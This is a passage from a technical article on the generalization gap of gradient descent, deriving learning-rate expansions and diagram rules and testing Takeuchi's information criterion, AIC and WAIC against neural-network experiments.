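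Litman and Guo describe a similar separation for neural networks using the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the model's outputs on different examples. Error falls fast in the directions that carry signal, while the remaining error stays in directions with near-zero eigenvalues, where it does not affect test predictions. In a linear model with squared loss, the nonzero eigenvalues of this kernel are $n$ times those of the training Hessian, so they set the same time scales as the curvatures $\lambda_k$.

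The gap can grow because the training loss falls or because the population loss rises, and the contribution of each changes during a run. Suppose the mean-estimation run starts at the true mean. After one step, the training loss has fallen by 0.00095 on average and the population loss has risen by 0.00005. After ten steps, the figures are 0.0044 and 0.0021, and in the limit the fall and the rise are both 0.005. At the true mean, the training loss has a slope but the population loss is at its minimum and therefore flat, so a small step towards the training average lowers the training loss much more than it raises the population loss.

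A run that starts away from the true mean must also cover the distance to it. If that distance is 1, the expected population loss falls until about step 44, and by then the gap has reached 99% of its limit. The loss on new data can therefore fall steadily while the gap grows.

When the learning rate is high enough that $\eta\lambda$ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum, and the gap oscillates around its limit. At $\eta\lambda=1.5$, the gap is 1.5 times its limit after one step, 0.75 times after two and 1.125 times after three. When $\eta\lambda$ is above 2, gradient descent diverges, and the expected gap can be negative. In the mean-estimation example with $\eta\lambda=2.5$, it is −0.0125 after two steps, because the second step moves the estimate to the opposite side of the true mean from the training average.

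If $\eta\lambda_k$ is at most 2 in every direction, no direction contributes a negative amount to the expected gap. So for quadratic losses with a common Hessian, stable gradient descent has a non-negative expected gap at every step, not only at the minimum.

### An expansion for any smooth loss

In most models, examples differ in curvature, and $H$ and $\Sigma$ change as the parameters move. The gap then has no general closed formula, but we can expand it in powers of the learning rate and of $1/n$. Roberts describes his results as the start of such a "dual expansion".

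Start from parameters $w_0$ chosen independently of the training set, and evaluate every gradient and Hessian there. After $s$ steps, the training gradient has changed from $g_S$ to $g_S-\eta sH_Sg_S$, up to terms in $\eta^2$. Adding up $t$ steps gives the total displacement

$$w_t-w_0=-\eta t\,g_S+\frac{\eta^2t(t-1)}{2}H_Sg_S+O(\eta^3).$$

A displacement $\Delta$ changes the gap by $-e\cdot\Delta-\tfrac12\Delta^\top(H_S-H)\Delta$, up to third order. Substituting the displacement gives

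$$\Delta\,\text{gap}=\eta t\,e\cdot g_S-\frac{\eta^2t(t-1)}{2}\,e^\top H_Sg_S-\frac{\eta^2t^2}{2}\,g_S^\top(H_S-H)g_S+O(\eta^3).$$

To average this over training sets, we can reuse two results from the one-step calculation. The product $e\cdot g_S$ has mean $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$, and $(H_S-H)e$ has mean $\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/(2n)$. To order $1/n$, the other two averages are

$$\mathbb{E}[e^\top H_Sg_S]=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{n}+\frac{G\cdot\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{2n},\qquad \mathbb{E}[g_S^\top(H_S-H)g_S]=\frac{G\cdot\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{n}.$$

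Collecting the terms gives the expected gap after $t$ full-batch steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]=\frac1n\left[\eta t\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma-\frac{\eta^2t(t-1)}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)-\frac{\eta^2t(3t-1)}{4}\,G\cdot\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\right]+O\!\left(\frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\right)+O(\eta^3).$$

For $t=1$, the $\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$ term vanishes and the last coefficient is ½, which agrees with the one-step result. For a quadratic loss with a common Hessian, $\Sigma$ is constant, so the last term vanishes. The other two terms match the first terms we get by expanding $(I-\eta H)^t$ in the exact formula.

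The $\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$ term gives the effect of curvature described above. The last term extends the one-step correction for a changing gradient variance to many steps. If the variance rises fast enough, this term outweighs the curvature term and the gap grows faster than the linear rule predicts.

The earlier example with loss $\tfrac12sw^2$, where $s$ is 0 or 2, tests all three terms at once. From $w=1$, the gap after $t$ steps is, to first order in $1/n$,

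$$\frac{\eta t}{n}(1-\eta)^{2t-1}.$$

Its expansion begins $\frac1n[\eta t-\eta^2t(2t-1)]$. The general formula gives the same terms, since here $G$, $H$ and $\Sigma$ all equal 1 and the slope of $\Sigma$ is 2.

In this model the gap rises and then falls to zero. At $\eta=0.1$, it peaks at about $0.19/n$ after five steps and drops to $0.03/n$ after twenty. Every example's loss is lowest at $w=0$, so a run that gets there fits the training set no better than new data. The variance after $s$ steps is about $0.9^{2s}$. Adding up the one-step formula $\eta\Sigma/n$ with these values gives a final gap of $0.53/n$ instead of zero, because the sum wrongly treats the parameters at each step as independent of the training set.

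### Keeping track of the terms with diagrams

Higher orders have many more terms, and diagrams make them easier to count. In each term's diagram, a dot represents a derivative of a single-example loss, and a line connects two derivatives that are multiplied together. A dot with one line is a gradient, and a dot with two is a Hessian. Each line comes from one parameter update and contributes a factor of $\eta$.

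In the training loss, one dot belongs to the example on which we measure the loss, and the others belong to examples that supplied the updates. Two dots refer to the same training example with probability $1/n$. If the match is between two update dots, it changes where the parameters go, which affects the training loss and the population loss alike and cancels from the gap. To order $1/n$, the gap therefore consists of the diagrams in which the measured example matches one of the update examples. There are four such cases up to order $\eta^2$:

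| Diagram | Weight | The measured example matches | Contribution to $n$ times the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| measured gradient – gradient | $\eta t$ | the other gradient | $\eta t\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ |
| measured gradient – Hessian – gradient | $\eta^2t(t-1)/2$ | the gradient at the far end | $-\frac{\eta^2t(t-1)}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$ |
| measured gradient – Hessian – gradient | $\eta^2t(t-1)/2$ | the Hessian | $-\frac{\eta^2t(t-1)}{4}G\cdot\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ |
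| gradient – measured Hessian – gradient | $\eta^2t^2/2$ | either gradient | $-\frac{\eta^2t^2}{2}G\cdot\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ |

The contributions add up to the expansion derived above. The weight $t(t-1)/2$ is the number of pairs made up of an earlier step, which shifts the parameters, and a later step, whose gradient changes because of that shift.

When three dots refer to the same example, the term is of order $1/n^2$ and contains a third moment of the derivatives. A theory that assumes Gaussian gradients can miss such terms. Tenka's (2020) MIT master's thesis, *A perturbative analysis of stochastic descent*, analyzes SGD at small learning rates without that assumption. It models training in discrete steps, so its theory includes non-Gaussian noise, unlike earlier analyses based on stochastic differential equations.

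Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-Dissipation Relations for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, explains that those stochastic equations scale the noise differently from SGD. They describe motion in continuous time, where the noise in a short interval $dt$ must scale as $\sqrt{dt}$. In SGD, the learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the noise as well as the mean gradient. If we identify $\eta$ with $dt$ and shrink both, the noise scales as $dt$ and disappears in the limit, leaving an ordinary differential equation. Yaida notes that the stochastic equations can still be a reasonable approximation when $\eta H$ is much smaller than 1 and the noise is Gaussian.

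Taking discrete steps also matters for full-batch descent, which has no minibatch noise. Gradient flow replaces $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ with $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. In the mean-estimation example, this changes the gap after ten steps from 0.0065 to 0.0063. At $\eta\lambda=1$, a single discrete step reaches the minimum and produces the full gap, while gradient flow over the same time produces 63% of the full gap.

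One corollary of Tenka's theory generalizes the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to a smooth estimator of overfitting. For a probability model fitted by maximum likelihood, the AIC estimates the expected gap in log loss as the number of parameters divided by $n$. The number of parameters is an integer, so a gradient method cannot adjust it gradually. Tenka therefore uses the smooth estimator for gradient-based model selection.

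The quadratic formula shows how a parameter count can become smooth. When a probability model is correctly specified, its gradient covariance at the true parameters equals its Hessian. Setting $\Sigma=H$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]=\frac1n\sum_k\big[1-(1-\eta\lambda_k)^t\big].$$

Each parameter counts for the fraction of the distance to the minimum that training has covered in its direction. For two parameters with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and $\eta=0.1$, the total count is 0.66 after ten steps, 1.63 after 1000 and 2 in the limit, where it agrees with the AIC. The count changes smoothly with the learning rate and the curvatures.

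Tenka also explains when and why flat minima overfit less than other minima. In the quadratic model, this depends on how the gradient variance changes with the curvature. After the same number of steps, a flatter minimum has a smaller gap if $\Sigma=H$ and $\eta\lambda$ stays below 1, but a larger gap if the variance is the same at both minima.

Diagrams can sometimes extend an expansion beyond its first few orders. In *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) expand the loss under gradient flow in powers of training time. Their model approximates a large tensor, an array with several indices, by a sum of products of vectors. In the diagrams, lines represent weights and nodes represent indices to sum over. Each further time derivative removes a line from each of two diagrams and joins the loose ends. Averaging over random initial weights pairs up the remaining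 lines.

As the tensor and the model grow, a small subset of the diagrams dominates. In several cases, Yarotsky and colleagues summed the whole series by turning it into a differential equation and solving it, and the solutions agreed very well with their experiments. A series in training time can therefore describe a long training run if it can be summed. Their results do not give a generalization gap, because they average over initial weights for one fixed target.

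### Where the expansion breaks down

The truncated expansion is reliable only while $\eta\lambda t$ is small in the directions that matter. The mean-estimation example shows how quickly it fails:

| Steps | Linear rule | Expansion to order $\eta^2$ | Exact gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 0.0050 | 0.0040 | 0.0041 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0055 | 0.0065 |
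| 20 | 0.0200 | 0.0010 | 0.0088 |
| 50 | 0.0500 | −0.0725 | 0.0099 |

At ten steps, the second-order term removes most of the linear rule's error. At fifty steps, this term is larger than the linear one, so the expansion gives a negative gap. Adding the next few orders only slightly extends the range of step counts over which the expansion is accurate, because the powers of $\eta\lambda t$ keep growing for many orders before the series begins to converge.

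In practice $\eta\lambda$ is often not small. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) observes that practitioners who train on full batches usually set the early learning rate just below the limit at which the curvature makes training unstable. Many runs exceed this limit. *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* studies runs in which the training loss falls over time although the usual stability condition does not hold, and finds that the curvature along the update oscillates near $2/\eta$.

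After ten steps at $\eta\lambda=1.9$, the expansion gives a gap of −143 times its limiting value, while the exact quadratic formula gives 0.65 times. In the same network, a direction with $\eta\lambda=0.001$ would still follow the linear rule closely after a few dozen steps. Even if the expansion is accurate in most directions, the total is wrong if a single direction where it fails this badly has appreciable gradient variance.

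The quadratic formula works for long runs and large values of $\eta\lambda$, but only if the Hessian is constant. Yaida derives a relation that can reveal when it is not. When the learning rate is small and the statistics of an SGD run have stopped changing, the mean squared training gradient is about $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\tilde C)$, where $\tilde C$ is the mean of the outer product of a minibatch gradient with itself and $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. If both matrices are constant, plotting the mean squared gradient against the learning rate gives a straight line. A bend means that the curvature or the noise changes over the region the run explores.

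The calculation can be extended to a changing Hessian if the sampling error is small. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) shows that small gradient noise shifts the parameters in proportion to the noise, even when the loss is not quadratic. A matrix called the propagator relates a shift at one time to the resulting shift at a later time. For full-batch descent, this matrix is a product of factors $I-\eta H$, one for each step, with $H$ evaluated at that step's parameters. The product replaces the power $(I-\eta H)^t$, but calculating it requires the Hessian along the whole path. The calculation is simpler if the Hessian changes little in the time the parameters take to respond to it.

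A Hessian can also be constant during training and still differ between examples. This happens in least squares with fixed features, where the training Hessian generally differs from the population Hessian. Suppose that in some direction the training loss has a curvature of 0.001 and the population loss has a curvature of 1, and that the parameters start at a distance of 1 along that direction from a minimum shared by both losses. The excess training loss starts at 0.0005, while the excess population loss starts at 0.5. At $\eta=0.1$, gradient descent takes about 10,000 steps to shrink the distance to 37% of its starting value.

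*On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) proves that the population loss can reach a given tolerance arbitrarily long after the training loss has reached its own, even when the kernel stays constant throughout training.

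## The gap at a minimum: Takeuchi's formula and its tests on neural networks

For a quadratic loss, gradient descent ends with an expected gap of $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)/n$, the Takeuchi information criterion (TIC). With enough data, the same expression holds approximately for any smooth loss with a well-defined minimum, whichever algorithm finds it. Kei Takeuchi derived the formula in 1976. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari rediscovered it in 1994 as the "network information criterion" (NIC), a tool for choosing the number of hidden units in a neural network. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues credit both in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2020), and knew of no earlier test of the formula on deep networks.

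### Two equal halves

Let $w^*$ be the minimum of the population loss and $w_S$ the minimum of the training loss. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, split the gap at $w_S$ into three differences:

$$L(w_S)-L_S(w_S)=\big[L(w_S)-L(w^*)\big]+\big[L(w^*)-L_S(w^*)\big]+\big[L_S(w^*)-L_S(w_S)\big].$$

The middle difference averages to zero, because $w^*$ does not depend on the training set. The other two depend on how far apart the minima are. At $w^*$ the population gradient is zero, so the training gradient there consists entirely of sampling error $e$, which has covariance $\Sigma/n$. To reach the minimum of the training loss, the parameters must move until the curvature has cancelled this error:

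$$w_S-w^*\approx-H^{-1}e.$$

This step uses the population Hessian in place of the training Hessian, which is accurate when $n$ is large. Near their minima, both losses are then parabolas with the same curvature. The population loss rises as we go from $w^*$ to $w_S$, and the training loss rises as we go back. The distance is the same, so both rise by

$$\tfrac12(w_S-w^*)^\top H\,(w_S-w^*)\approx\tfrac12\,e^\top H^{-1}e,$$

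which averages to $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)/n$. Adding the two gives Takeuchi's formula.

Half of the gap therefore comes from the training loss at $w_S$ being lower than the population loss at $w^*$, and half from the population loss at $w_S$ being higher. If TIC is 0.02, the fitted model's population loss is only about 0.01 above the best achievable. For the coin with two tosses, the expected training loss, the best achievable population loss and the expected population loss were ¼, ½ and ¾, so each half is ¼.

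On any one dataset, the middle difference is not zero, and in a small model this sampling noise can be much larger than the expected gap. Much of the noise cancels when we compare two models on the same data. If both models contain the true distribution, they have the same loss at $w^*$ on every example, so their middle differences are identical. A correction smaller than the noise in the training loss can therefore still help us choose between models.

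Removing example $i$ from the training set moves the minimum by about $H^{-1}g_i/n$, which raises the loss on that example by about $g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i/n$. The average of this increase over the training set is TIC, so for large $n$ TIC agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation, a result that Naganuma and colleagues trace to Stone (1977).

### Akaike's criterion as a special case

Takeuchi's formula reduces to Akaike's estimate of the gap (AIC), which is $d/n$ for a model with $d$ parameters, if the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a probability model $q_w$ and the data come from $q_{w^*}$.

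To see why, start from the fact that probabilities add up to one, $\int q_w(z)\,dz=1$. The per-example gradient is $g=-\nabla\log q_w$, so differentiating once gives $\int q_w\,g\,dz=0$. Differentiating again gives

$$\int q_w\,h\,dz-\int q_w\,gg^\top dz=0,$$

where $h$ is the Hessian of the loss on one example. At $w=w^*$ the averages are over the true distribution. The first integral is then $H$, and the second is $\Sigma$ because the mean gradient is zero. With $\Sigma=H$, the product $H^{-1}\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, whose trace is $d$.

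AIC and TIC can differ when the model is wrong. The squared loss $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$ is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution with variance 1. A coin with faces 0 and 2 also has variance 1, so for two tosses AIC gives the correct gap of ½, even though a coin toss is not normal. If the faces are 0 and 4, the variance is 4 and the true gap is 2. TIC gives 2, but AIC still gives ½.

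For this reason, the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)$ is also called the "effective number of parameters". It can be smaller or larger than $d$. For the second coin, it is 4, although the model has one parameter.

Weight decay, a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}|w|^2$ added to the training loss, lowers the count. The penalty adds $\mu$ to the curvature in every direction, so the sampling error moves the minimum by only $-(H+\mu I)^{-1}e$. The expected gap becomes

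$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\approx\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(H+\mu I)^{-1}\Sigma\big],$$

with $H$ and $\Sigma$ at the minimum of the penalized population loss. A direction whose curvature is far below $\mu$ then contributes very little unless its gradient variance is large compared with $\mu$.

### Why curvature or gradient variance alone is not enough

Many researchers have tried to predict the gap from the flatness of the minimum. Thomas and colleagues argue that any such attempt must fail in some cases, because the Hessian measures how much a shift in the data matters but not how large the shift is. The gradient covariance has the opposite limitation. Three models with two parameters each, all fitted to 100 examples, illustrate both:

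| Model | Curvatures | Gradient variances | $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ | $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ | TIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 0.1 | 10 and 0.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.02 |
| B | 10 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 10 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.1 and 10 | 0.1 and 10 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.02 |

Models A and B have the same Hessian, and models B and C have the same gradient covariance, but the gaps within each pair differ by a factor of 50. The traces of the two matrices can't explain these differences, since each trace is the same in all three models. In model B, most of the gradient variance lies in the flat direction, where it adds most to the gap.

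The ratio $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/\mathrm{tr}\,H$ also depends on the units of the parameters. Suppose we replace the first parameter of model B with $u$, where $w_1=u/10$. The model makes the same predictions and has the same gap. But the curvature and the gradient variance for this parameter both fall by a factor of 100, so $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ drops from 10.1 to 0.2 and the ratio rises from 1 to 50. TIC stays at 1.00, because the factor of 100 cancels in $H^{-1}\Sigma$.

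### Networks with flat directions

Takeuchi's derivation requires an invertible Hessian. Neural networks violate this condition, as a two-parameter model shows. Let the prediction be $abx$, where $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$, let the loss be $\tfrac12(y-abx)^2$, and let $y$ have normal noise of variance 1 around a true line through the origin. Only the product $ab$ affects the predictions, so fitting $a$ and $b$ is the same as fitting one slope. The expected gap is $1/n$, whereas AIC gives $2/n$.

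At a minimum of the loss, this model has curvature $a^2+b^2$ in one direction and zero in the other, along which $a$ grows and $b$ shrinks with their product unchanged. TIC is undefined because $H$ has no inverse. But the loss on every example is also constant along the flat direction, so the gradients have no variance there. If we leave that direction out, the curvature and gradient variance are equal in the remaining direction, and TIC gives the correct $1/n$.

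A network with ReLU activations, which pass positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero, has such a direction for every hidden unit. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor does not change the network's output.

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, and the fitted parameters are approximately normally distributed around the best ones. A model that fails any of these conditions is singular. Neural networks are singular, and Naganuma and colleagues state that TIC therefore has no established justification for them in general.

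Directions with small but nonzero curvature are harder to handle than exactly flat ones, for two reasons. First, small estimation errors have large effects. If the curvature is $10^{-8}$ and we overestimate the gradient variance by $10^{-6}$, we overestimate the effective number of parameters by 100. Second, training may never reach the minimum along such a direction. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of $10^{-6}$, the finite-time quadratic formula gives only about 1% of the final contribution after 100,000 steps, so TIC overstates the contribution about a hundredfold.

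Thomas and colleagues discard every direction whose curvature is less than a thousandth of the largest. Lower cutoffs sometimes made their estimates very noisy, and higher ones made them far too low. The result therefore depends on a cutoff they chose by experiment.

A cutoff is correct for exact symmetries such as the one in the product model, but for slow directions it is only a rough substitute for the finite-time formula. In the quadratic model, if the steepest direction has $\eta\lambda=1$, a direction at the cutoff has $\eta\lambda=0.001$ and is 95% fitted after 3000 steps. A longer run would overfit in many of the directions that this cutoff discards.

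Naganuma and colleagues instead add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian before inverting it, which they call damping. The resulting formula has the same form as the one for weight decay. If the network was trained without weight decay, however, damping removes contributions from the flattest directions, and those contributions may be real.

### Approximations for large networks

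Even with a suitable treatment of flat directions, the full matrices are too large for most networks. Naganuma and colleagues calculate that the exact TIC of ResNet-8, a small image classifier, would require nearly 200 terabytes of memory. Inverting a $d \times d$ matrix also takes on the order of $d^3$ operations.

A common first step is to replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which is the average outer product of the gradient with itself when labels are drawn from the model's own predictions instead of the data. Calculating $F$ needs only first derivatives, and Naganuma and colleagues draw only one label per example.

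They state that $F$ and $H$ are exactly equal for ReLU networks with the usual cross-entropy loss. This is true of entries within a single layer, and so of the trace, but not in general of entries that link different layers. The same is true of the product model, where the second derivative with respect to $a$ and $b$ contains the residual term $-x(y-abx)$, which averages to zero at the population minimum but not elsewhere.

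The next step is to drop most of the matrix. The block-diagonal approximation ignores interactions between layers, and the diagonal approximation ignores all interactions between parameters:

$$\frac1n\sum_j\frac{\Sigma_{jj}}{H_{jj}}.$$

This takes only $d$ divisions. In the small networks that Naganuma and colleagues tested, the diagonal approximation with $F$ was 50 times faster than the exact calculation.

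The ratio $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/\mathrm{tr}\,H$ takes even less computation, because it needs no individual entries. Naganuma and colleagues point out that it is a lower bound on the sum of the diagonal ratios, but the bound can be very loose. For 1000 independent copies of the product model and $n = 10{,}000$ examples, the true gap is 0.1. The diagonal approximation gives 0.2, because it counts both parameters of each pair. The trace ratio is 1 however many copies there are, so dividing it by $n$ gives 0.0001.

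Thomas and colleagues explain why the ratio can still be useful for ranking models. If $\Sigma$ is $\alpha$ times the curvature matrix $H$, then $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)$ is $\alpha$ times the number of directions that are not flat. The trace ratio is $\alpha$, so both quantities rank models with the same number of such directions in the same order.

### WAIC: replacing the inverse with a posterior

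The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed a criterion that remains valid for singular models, the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC). It uses a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting given the data. If we draw parameters $w$ from the posterior, the loss on each training example varies from draw to draw. WAIC estimates the gap as the average of these variances:

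$$\frac1n\sum_i\mathrm{Var}_w\big[\ell(w,z_i)\big].$$

This is the generalization gap of the Bayesian prediction, which averages the predicted probabilities over the posterior, rather than the gap of a single fitted model.

For a regular model, this agrees with TIC, with the spread of the posterior taking the place of the inverse Hessian. With enough data, the posterior is approximately normal around $w_S$ with covariance $H^{-1}/n$. To first order, the loss on example $i$ then has variance $g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i/n$, and averaging over examples gives $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)/n$.

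In the product model, the posterior extends far along the flat direction, but no example's loss changes along it. All of the variance in the losses comes from the slope $ab$, so WAIC gives about $1/n$ without a cutoff.

Sampling the posterior takes the most computation, and Naganuma and colleagues consider it impractical for large networks. They mention a less demanding method by Okuno and Yano, who generate the samples by adding noise to gradient steps and so avoid second derivatives.

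### Tests on small networks

Thomas and colleagues made exact calculation possible by shrinking the images to 7 by 7 gray pixels. They first trained networks with one hidden layer on 2000 photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. In one series they varied the hidden layer from 8 to 100 units. In another they kept 70 units and replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels with random ones. They averaged each result over three training runs. Networks with more than 20 hidden units could fit the training data completely.

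In both series, TIC followed the measured gap more closely than AIC did. A network with 70 hidden units has 4210 parameters, so AIC gives a gap of 2.1 however many labels are random. TIC also did better than "sensitivity", the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the input image. Sensitivity treats all changes to an image as equally likely.

A larger experiment covered five architectures, from logistic regression to small convolutional networks, with three datasets, three learning rates, two batch sizes and five training set sizes from 5000 to 50,000. Thomas and colleagues found TIC to be "an excellent estimator of the generalization gap", while the trace of the Hessian had a much weaker relationship to the gap.

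Replacing $H$ with $F$ made almost no difference. The trace ratio worked best for large gaps and tended to overestimate small ones, by a factor that differed between datasets. It may have worked because the gradient covariance, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix became closely aligned after a short initial phase, with the gradient covariance larger than the other two.

These tests support the formula as a description of the gap but not as a way to predict it from training data. Thomas and colleagues calculated both matrices on labeled test images, which can be used to measure the test loss directly.

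### Tests near the neural tangent kernel regime

Naganuma and colleagues extended the tests to more than 5000 trained models, with 12 architectures and four datasets. The largest network, VGG-16, had about 134 million parameters. They expected TIC to work near the neural tangent kernel regime, which very wide networks approach. In this regime, the parameters move so little during training that the gradients of the network's outputs, and therefore the kernel, stay almost constant. The outputs are then approximately linear in the parameters:

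$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla_wf(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

where $w_0$ is the random starting point. The training loss becomes convex, as in linear regression.

They used the number of parameters per training example, $d/n$, as a proxy for closeness to this regime. They acknowledge that a large ratio does not guarantee a constant kernel, and did not measure how much the kernel changed. They left out batch normalization and data augmentation to stay closer to the regime.

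For each of 15 combinations of network and dataset, they trained models with different learning rates, momentum and other settings, then correlated the trace ratio with the gap across those models. The gap was the absolute difference between training and test loss. The table lists ten combinations. TinyMNIST consists of shrunken MNIST digits, skip connections let a layer's input bypass the layer, and a linear network has no activation functions.

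| Network | Data | $d/n$ | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | TinyMNIST | 0.09 | −0.46 | −0.31 |
| 3 layers | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.63 | −0.77 |
| 3 layers, skip connections | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.35 |
| 3 layers, linear, skip connections | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 6 layers | MNIST | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Simple convolutional network | MNIST | 269 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
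| 6 layers, linear | CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3358 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

In the larger networks, the ratio correlated with the gap, but the individual traces of the Hessian, Fisher matrix and gradient covariance did not. In the small nonlinear networks, the ratio correlated negatively with the gap. Approximating the full trace $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1}\Sigma)$ by the ratio did not cause this in the three-layer network, because the full trace also had a rank correlation of −0.62 with the gap. In the two-layer network, the full trace did better than the ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.53.

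This pattern is the opposite of what we would expect from Takeuchi's derivation, which requires many more examples than parameters. The TinyMNIST networks meet that condition, but VGG-16 does not.

Naganuma and colleagues argue that the tangent kernel regime restores the conditions of a regular model, because the kernel is positive definite and shares its eigenvalues with the Fisher matrix. But the two matrices share only their nonzero eigenvalues. With $n$ training examples and ten classes, the Fisher matrix calculated on the training set has at most $10n$ nonzero eigenvalues, so for VGG-16 more than 99% of its eigenvalues are zero. The loss is convex but has infinitely many minima. The argument therefore does not explain the high correlations they observed.

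TIC may have failed on the small networks because the differences in the gap that it needed to predict were comparable to the noise in the measured loss. With 0.02 parameters per example, AIC would give a gap of only 0.02. The average loss on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.01 if the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across images.

Many runs may also have stopped far from a minimum. The three-layer networks trained for only 300 steps, at learning rates as low as 0.0001. At that rate and without momentum, the finite-time formula implies that a direction with a curvature of about 33 reaches 63% of its final contribution, and flatter directions reach less. But the six-layer MNIST networks also trained for 300 steps and had a high rank correlation, so short training cannot be the whole explanation.

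TIC also followed the gap during training, so Naganuma and colleagues tried using it to stop unpromising runs early. They trained ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 with several sets of hyperparameters and repeatedly discarded the worst. Ranking runs by TIC plus training loss left the run with the best final performance, while ranking by validation loss left the third-best. This was a single comparison, so chance could account for the difference. Their printed criterion also adds the trace to the average loss without dividing by $n$. This cannot affect correlations within one setting, but it would change the ranking if the software also omitted the division.

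### What the trace ratio measures on held-out data

The correlations may also be high because the estimates reflect overconfidence on held-out data, whether or not the network is at a minimum. Naganuma and colleagues calculated their estimates on validation data, and Thomas and colleagues used test data. For a classifier, the numerator of the ratio uses gradients with the true labels, and the denominator uses gradients with labels drawn from the model's predictions. If the predicted probabilities are correct, the labels have the same distribution in both, so the ratio is 1. If the model is overconfident, the true labels produce larger gradients, so the ratio exceeds 1.

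Suppose a two-class classifier assigns probability 0.99 to its chosen class on every image and makes no mistakes on its training data. The derivative of the loss with respect to its raw score has size 0.01 when it is right and 0.99 when it is wrong. For simplicity, assume the score is equally sensitive to the parameters on all images, so that this factor cancels from the ratio.

| Errors on new data | Trace ratio on training data | Trace ratio on new data | Generalization gap |
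|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.046 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.46 |

The ratio rises almost in proportion to the gap on new data but is the same for both classifiers on the training data. A trace ratio calculated on held-out data can therefore correlate strongly with the gap simply because it reflects the model's confident mistakes on that data, even if Takeuchi's derivation does not apply to the network.

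A fairer test of TIC as a predictor would use only training data. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. They compared 40 measures of generalization on image classifiers, calculating all of them from the CIFAR-10 training data before evaluating the models on any corrupted images.

### Rankings on clean and corrupted images

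The benchmark covers three convolutional architectures, which Nakai and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with many combinations of optimizer, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. They grouped runs that differed in only one of these settings, then ranked the runs in each group by each measure and by generalization gap. A measure's score is the Kendall correlation between its ranking and the ranking by gap, averaged over the groups. The score is 1 if the rankings always match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are always reversed. For TIC they used the diagonal approximation.

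They measured the gap on the ordinary test images, on versions with corruptions such as noise (CIFAR-10-C), and on versions with sequences of small perturbations (CIFAR-10-P).

| Measure | Ordinary test images | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIC, diagonal | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| WAIC | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| AIC | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
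| Adaptive sharpness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss, relative to step length, that a short step in the parameters can cause. It scored highest of all 40 measures on ordinary images, but its score was only 0.19.

TIC's overall score on ordinary images was near zero, but the score depended on which setting varied. It was 0.32 among runs that differed only in learning rate and −0.23 among runs that differed only in weight decay, so TIC tended to put the weight-decay runs in the wrong order. The benchmark's formula uses the Hessian $H$ of the loss without the penalty, but for a network trained with weight decay it should use $H+\mu I$. This omission may explain part of the reversal.

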